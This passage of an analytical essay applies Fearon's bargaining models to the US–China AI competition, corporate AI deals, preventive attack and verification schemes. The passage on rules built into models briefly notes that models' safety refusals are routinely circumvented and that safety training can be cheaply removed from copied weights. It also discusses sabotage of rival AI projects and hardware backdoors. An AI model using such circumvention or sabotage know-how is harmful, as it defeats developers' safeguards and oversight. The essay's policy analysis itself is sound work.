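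The US government now treats large rentals of computing power like shipments of chips. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls. Its new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, counted across linked sites, which is about 760 H200s by Nvidia's published speeds. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule does not distinguish between training a model and running one.

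China's draft would instead restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but leave foreigners free to use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This separates benefit from power more cleanly, since a customer who sends questions to a model never holds the model itself (though the customer may be able to train an imitation on the answers). The American rule formally removed the Biden administration's January 2025 control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

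China's commerce ministry objected that the remote-access rule departed from an "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. China had no court in which to enforce any agreement between the presidents, so its remedy was retaliation.

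### Whether to sell

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that America should keep selling chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market. The strategic argument for selling is that a steady supply of American chips keeps the buyer dependent on them and gives it less reason to develop its own, so the seller keeps the power to cut off that supply. In Fearon's terms, the sale would weaken the buyer's position in the next negotiation.

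The argument for withholding chips is that they strengthen the buyer, as land does. Bresnick argued that selling them would not make China dependent on the United States anyway, because China is building its own chip industry while it uses American chips. Its officials have told data-centre operators to get more than half their chips from domestic producers, while its leading AI companies use American hardware for the work that needs it most. China also knows that the United States could restrict access again at any time, so a pause in the controls won't persuade it to stop investing in its own chips.

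These positions are compatible to a degree, because a buyer can gain military strength from the chips it already has and still lose leverage over its future supply. The evidence favours Bresnick on which effect is larger and which lasts longer. Chips keep working for years after deliveries stop, while the threat of a cutoff weakens with use. CSIS noted that when the United States briefly restricted chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to domestic suppliers, and that its urgency did not fade when the restriction ended a few weeks later. But the same episode counts against withholding chips, since the controls also pushed China to build substitutes. Bresnick replies that China is already so committed to self-sufficiency that strict controls would add little to the effort.

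Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes the assumption in both cases that chips matter a great deal. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, developers keep getting more out of less compute, and much of AI's value comes from widespread use, which smaller models can support. Gupta and Reddie added that dangerous military systems may need very little compute. Ukraine's forces run small models on devices with roughly a fourteenth of an H200's power.

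In the model, this objection means that the power function is flatter. A change in holdings shifts the odds only slightly, so selling would be less dangerous and refusing to sell would be less useful. However, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one about small military systems might suggest. Chatham House accepted that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but objected to treating chips as a permanent chokepoint. Bresnick also saw the controls as a delaying tactic, so the two disagree mainly about how useful a delay is.

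A delay also requires other suppliers to cooperate. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, gets nearly 30 per cent of its sales from China. Bauerle Danzman asked why the Netherlands would keep giving up that business to support a policy when Washington sells exemptions to it.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Companies can face the same problem, as in Fearon's example of rival firms bargaining over market shares. Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar difficulty because each was helping to build a possible competitor. Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 and supplied its computing power in return for rights to OpenAI's technology.

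The original arrangement also allowed for something like a jump in power. Microsoft's licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board decided whether the company had achieved it. The board could therefore have cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, from the company's most valuable technology.

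By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft could each hurt the other. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a more conventional company. According to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI and Microsoft Tensions Are Reaching a Boiling Point* (2025), OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking regulators to review the contract. The alternative to a deal was a costly legal and commercial fight, which is a better analogue of war in Fearon's model than a refused chip sale is.

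Microsoft and OpenAI settled in October 2025, and Microsoft's announcement, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, set out the terms. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with others.

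The deal made the jump much smaller, since a declaration of AGI would no longer end Microsoft's access to the models. It also improved both companies' outside options, because OpenAI could look for compute elsewhere and Microsoft could develop its own models. And Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 per cent in the restructured company, so unlike the states in Fearon's model, it would share in the gains if OpenAI grew stronger.

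Most importantly, a court can enforce the contract. If OpenAI withheld a model in 2031, Microsoft could sue, whereas Finland would have had no court to turn to if Stalin had demanded more islands. This makes the commitment problem between the companies milder but doesn't eliminate it. A contract cannot cover every situation, and a party that has become much stronger can press for new terms, as OpenAI did in 2025.

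### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Enforcement is less certain when one of the parties is a government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

Both sides had outside options, since the Pentagon could buy from other developers and Anthropic had a large commercial business. But unlike an ordinary customer, the Pentagon could also punish a supplier for holding out, which made Anthropic's outside option worse than just losing the sale.

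Anthropic and the government were bargaining over control of future use. Giving way would have left Anthropic with little say over later uses of a model that the military had come to rely on, or left the government dependent on a company that could object again. The appeals court took the government's concern seriously. On September 25, 2026, it upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the September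 ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic could take the government to court, which no state can do to a stronger neighbour. But the courts were deciding whether the government had punished the company lawfully, not enforcing a promise about how the military uses a model. To enforce such a promise, even one written into a contract, Anthropic would have to find out that the Pentagon had broken it, and much of the evidence would probably be classified.

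## Advanced AI as a sudden jump in power, and ways to make restraint credible

Chip sales change the balance of power gradually, but the AI that runs on the chips might change it suddenly. Fearon considered this possibility in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, which RAND and Perry World House commissioned. The essay doesn't use or cite his 1996 model, but it addresses the kind of jump that leads to war in that model. Fearon denied that reaching AGI first would bring a "discontinuous leap" in military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival.

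### Fearon on AI and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a state could turn economic growth into a larger army and conquer a poorer neighbour. Fearon argued that this no longer works against a nuclear state, however much growth AGI brings. He compared a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may outbid a stronger opponent.

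To escape this, a state would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons or block almost all of them. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at the same time, using thousands of components that nobody could test together. A near-perfect defence would be harder still, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A rival could smuggle in small bombs the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon thought neither approach was likely to succeed unless AI could control people's minds. He worried more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

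Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, objected that Fearon discounted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because nobody can say what it could do. They noted that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This is a fair reply to Fearon's doubts about whether superintelligence is worth defining, but it is less effective against his list of countermeasures, which rely on physical limits and missing information that more intelligence might not overcome.

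His argument is more vulnerable on timing, because AI might improve faster than a state can isolate its command systems from computer networks or hide more weapons. Leaders could also act on a mistaken belief. In the same collection, Karl Mueller pointed out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if no such strike were possible.

### The argument for attacking first

The case for a preventive attack starts from a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition could constrain its holder. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discussed how AI might produce one, for example through new weapons or devastating cyberattacks, but stressed that this may not be technically possible. If it is, promises made beforehand become much less credible. Other countries can normally punish a state for breaking its word by withdrawing trade or cooperation,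 but that threat has little effect on a state that no longer needs them.

This is the commitment problem from Fearon's 1995 article. The weaker state's rival builds the source of power itself, and the weaker state has to decide whether to let the work continue. In Fearon's 1996 game, the weaker state instead hands over the source of power.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* concludes that no assurance would be enough. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. The article favours deterrence by sabotage, which its supporters call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, each great power would threaten to disable a rival's project before it became dangerous, using cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres and power supplies.

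IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three claims: that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, that China would therefore sabotage the American project, and that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Each claim depends on the one before it, so if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect China, the argument fails at the first claim.

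Sabotage also has practical problems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued in *Against racing to AGI* that a state might have to fire missiles at a data centre to carry out its threat, which could lead to nuclear war. They also expected that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, which would leave a saboteur with no obvious target.

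*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AGI race, shows how much depends on assuming total dominance. In a nuclear standoff, the model makes a first strike worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. If π is 0.9, I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth about 122. If D doubles, the prize must be worth about 233, so the prospect of greater destruction discourages an attack.

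In the model's AGI race, D has no such effect. A player that waits does not reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, because its rival carries on, and the waiting player gets almost nothing if the rival succeeds. But the model assumes that the value of coming second is close to zero, and Fearon disputes this.

### Why states might hold back

RAND's study of preventive attack, which Burdette and Demelash first released as a working paper, analysed three scenarios and four variables. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quoted the variables from a later version: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk of attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid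 change and a lasting benefit from being first.

The study found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, although it concluded that war is unlikely in either case. This fits the bargaining models, because a state that has AGI first and expects others to catch up is a declining power, even though it is the strongest. It may never again be able to attack so easily.

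Rendall and colleagues gave further reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless.

The first of these reasons is getting weaker. Rendall and colleagues themselves quoted President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also allowed that a state might risk nuclear war if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A race could also make war over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely.

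### How fast, how large and how visible

These disagreements are about the shape of the power function, or how AI capability affects the odds of victory. The speed of the change matters first. Suppose δ is 0.9, so holding everything forever is worth 10, and war destroys a fifth of that value. A declining state makes the offers, and its rival's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.9. War now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 to the declining state.

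If the whole rise comes in the next period, the rival can then insist on 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, which is worth 6.48 today. That leaves the declining state at most 3.52, so it attacks. If the same rise takes ten equal steps, the declining state can keep nearly everything in the early periods, and the rival's larger demands come later. Peace is then worth about 6.76 to the declining state, so it does not attack. But a very patient state would attack in both cases, because the total rise of 0.5 is above Powell's threshold of 0.25.

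The risk of war also depends on its cost, which a decisive strategic advantage would change. Suppose two very patient states have equal odds of winning, but a nuclear war would destroy 60 per cent of everything they value. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 per period to each. One of them then becomes certain to win. If its rival can still retaliate, conquest is worth only 0.4 to the stronger state. The weaker state can offer 0.4 and keep 0.6, which is more than the 0.2 it would get by fighting now, so it has no reason to attack before the shift.

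If AI also makes retaliation impossible, the stronger state can take everything without suffering losses. The weaker state then gets nothing by waiting, so it does better to fight for 0.2. The stronger state's better odds would not have caused this war if conquest still meant heavy losses, which is why it matters so much whether nuclear deterrence survives.

In both examples, a preventive attack is a war that settles the matter for good. A real strike on a data centre might delay a programme by only a year or two, or it might start a nuclear war that left the attacker worse off than submission. The RAND study similarly said that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought they could avoid a general war.

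Progress in AI has made a rapid shift in power easier to imagine. Rendall and colleagues cited a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this within a decade, and a few think it has already happened. AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering. This may be the beginning of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build better AI systems and progress keeps accelerating.

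However, a benchmark measures how well a model performs a set of tasks, while p(x), the chance of winning a war, depends on a particular enemy and how it responds. Fearon gave the example of an AI that comes up with a brilliant idea for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. Such delays make the effect of a sudden technical advance more gradual. The odds of winning could also jump while benchmark scores rise steadily, if a model becomes able to do something of great military importance, such as finding submarines.

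Rivals may not see a sudden jump in power coming. Rendall and colleagues noted that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show which algorithms are running inside it. Debs and Monteiro's argument about hidden investment therefore applies strongly to AI. Rivals may also see a threat where none exists. Patell and Guest cited research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power.

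### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest asked how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Their formal model has two kinds of American government, one restrained and one aggressive, and a rival that cannot tell them apart. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive war, and the aggressive government would gain 100 from dominating its rival. If it would lose 30 in reputation by breaking a public promise, the aggressive government will make the promise, wait until it has the advantage, and then break it for a net gain of 70. The promise restrains the aggressive government only if the loss from breaking it is at least 100.

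Making a sacrifice in advance to show good faith works even less well. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate. The aggressive government would therefore match any sacrifice a restrained one was willing to make, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

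The penalty for breaking a promise could be small. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. A sincere government may also change its mind or lose power. Patell and Guest suggested giving Congress more say over first strikes, but the law's wording would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might use no soldiers and end much sooner.

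Public commitments could prevent a war if the rival is uncertain whether the United States would dominate it, even though they are hard to enforce and don't shrink or slow the jump in power. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if dominated and 20 if it attacked, so it attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. It sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would obtain one. If it is sure that the United States would use the advantage, the chance of domination is 25 per cent and it attacks. If a promise persuades it that the chance of such use is 50 per cent, the chance of domination falls to 12.5 per cent and it doesn't attack.

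The United States could make its promise more enforceable by giving a third party something valuable to hold in escrow. Patell and Guest suggested housing many American AI chips in another jurisdiction. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. The penalty might again be too small, because a country with powerful AI might consider the chips a trivial loss or take them back by force. Patell and Guest thought the United States very unlikely to accept this arrangement today.

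### Rules built into models and weapons

Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave. If every capable American model reliably refused to help attack another state, the United States could gain the economic benefits of AI with less of the military power. This would shrink the jump in power, much as Chadefaux's rising states shrank theirs by giving up warships.

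No developer can yet guarantee such refusals. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its safety training. A rival would also need to be confident that no unrestricted model existed in secret. Even a model that always refused to plan an attack might help invent a technology that the armed forces could use without it, or help build a successor without the rule. Making the rule permanent could also leave developers unable to correct a model whose goals turned out to be wrong.

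For now, such a rule is mainly another public promise. It might be slightly harder to break than one made in a speech, particularly if the government had to follow a public procedure to change it.

Patell and Guest also considered building limits into weapons. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack would shrink the jump in offensive power, but it would need a way to detect who attacked first, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false information. A weapon that disables itself over a rival's territory is simpler, because it only needs to detect its own location.

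### Guarantees in hardware

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed adding a secure processor to AI chips that could prove what a chip had done and restrict what it did in future. Countries could use it to verify compliance with a cap on training compute, or to block any training run that exceeded the cap. A cap would slow the jump in power, and verification would give rivals warning of it. In principle, an agreement could also require the leading country to share access to its models, which would shrink the jump by raising its rivals' power along with its own. If the chips blocked violations automatically, countries' promises would be enforceable without a court.

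Each country would worry that the designer had left itself a secret way in. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One of their solutions is to have two rival blocs design the protective casing for each other's chips, since each would then want the casing to be as strong as possible.

An international body would also have to inspect production. If it tested one finished device in every thousand, it would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only about a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. That testing rate may be good enough for a cap on training, because breaking the cap would take many chips. It is much less reassuring for a rule about who may possess a finished model, because a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract the model.

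A state could also evade a cap by training models on a hidden stockpile of ordinary chips, and better algorithms would gradually reduce the number of chips it needed. The secure processors might take several years to develop, so a sudden advance in AI could come before they were ready.

Other proposals put less weight on controlling AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommended making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, however fast AI progresses. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

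The RAND study of preventive attack suggested spreading AI development over several well-protected data centres. An attack would then require more resources and be less likely to succeed, but this would not slow the jump in power or make any promise enforceable. The proposal also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if each side's data centres remain vulnerable.
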